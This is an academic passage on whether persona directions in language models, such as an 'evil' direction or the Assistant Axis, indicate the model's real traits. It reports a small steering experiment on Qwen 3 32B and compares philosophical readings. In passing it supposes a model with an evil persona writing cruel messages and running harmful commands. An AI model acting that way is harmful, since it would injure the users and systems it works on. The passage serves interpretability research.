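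Interpretationists think successful prediction can show that a system has the beliefs and desires attributed to it, not only that attributing them is useful. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett the view that having beliefs and desires is a matter of behaving in ways that make sense given them. For Dennett, a system that can be predicted well by attributing beliefs and desires to it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply the idea to language models and, according to Beckmann and Butlin, attribute to a model in a conversation the desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, along with whatever goals the prompt sets.

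For traits, this would mean that a trained model is evil if treating it as evil accurately predicts its conduct across many situations, without a complicated set of exceptions. The evidence for the trait is then the model's whole pattern of behaviour, which the direction only helps to forecast, so correctly forecasting one outcome would be far too little. Beckmann and Butlin argue that attributing characters to models improves the predictions, because a model in a long conversation can drift, unprompted, into a character that claims to be conscious. The desires that Goldstein and Lederman list would not lead anyone to expect this.

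Representationalists agree that predictions matter, but they also look for an internal state that has the right content and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that persona vectors are "gateway features", directions that control access to a large repertoire of learned behaviour. If so, changing an "evil" direction would change the behaviour it predicts, unlike a barometer, which predicts the weather without affecting it. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also considers both internal representations and dispositions to act.

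Beckmann and Butlin tested part of this idea on Qwen 3 32B, using the Assistant Axis and a conversation in which the model had come to claim it was conscious. They shifted the stored information from the model's earlier replies by about 15 per cent along the axis, without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited model called itself a "language model" each time. The model's later answers evidently depended on the stored information, which is the kind of role a representationalist looks for. The experiment was small, and Beckmann and Butlin call it preliminary.

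Their other experiment suggests that a label may need to specify whose trait the direction represents. When they held the model close to the assistant end of the axis only while it was writing, the projections on the user's words hardly changed. This suggests that the axis represents the user, not the model, on those words. They also discuss similar evidence from Gilg and colleagues. A direction for liking a task was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for phishing emails when the model was its usual assistant, but strongly active for phishing emails when it had an evil character. An "evil" direction might similarly represent the evil of whoever is speaking, in which case a high projection on a user's threats would not be evidence about the model.

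*Fictionalism about Personas* argues instead that personas are fictional characters that the model generates. "Evil" would then describe the character and not the model that writes its lines, just as "jealous" describes Othello. Forecasts can't decide between this view and realism about the model's traits, because both lead us to expect that a model with an evil persona will write cruel messages and, if it controls a computer, run harmful commands.

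The readings differ more when a model becomes cruel without moving along the direction. A representationalist who thinks the direction is the model's representation of evil would have to explain how the model became cruel without moving along it. An interpretationist would still call the model evil, because its behaviour fits the description, and would conclude only that the direction is a less reliable indicator than it seemed. An instrumentalist would look for a direction that forecasts better.
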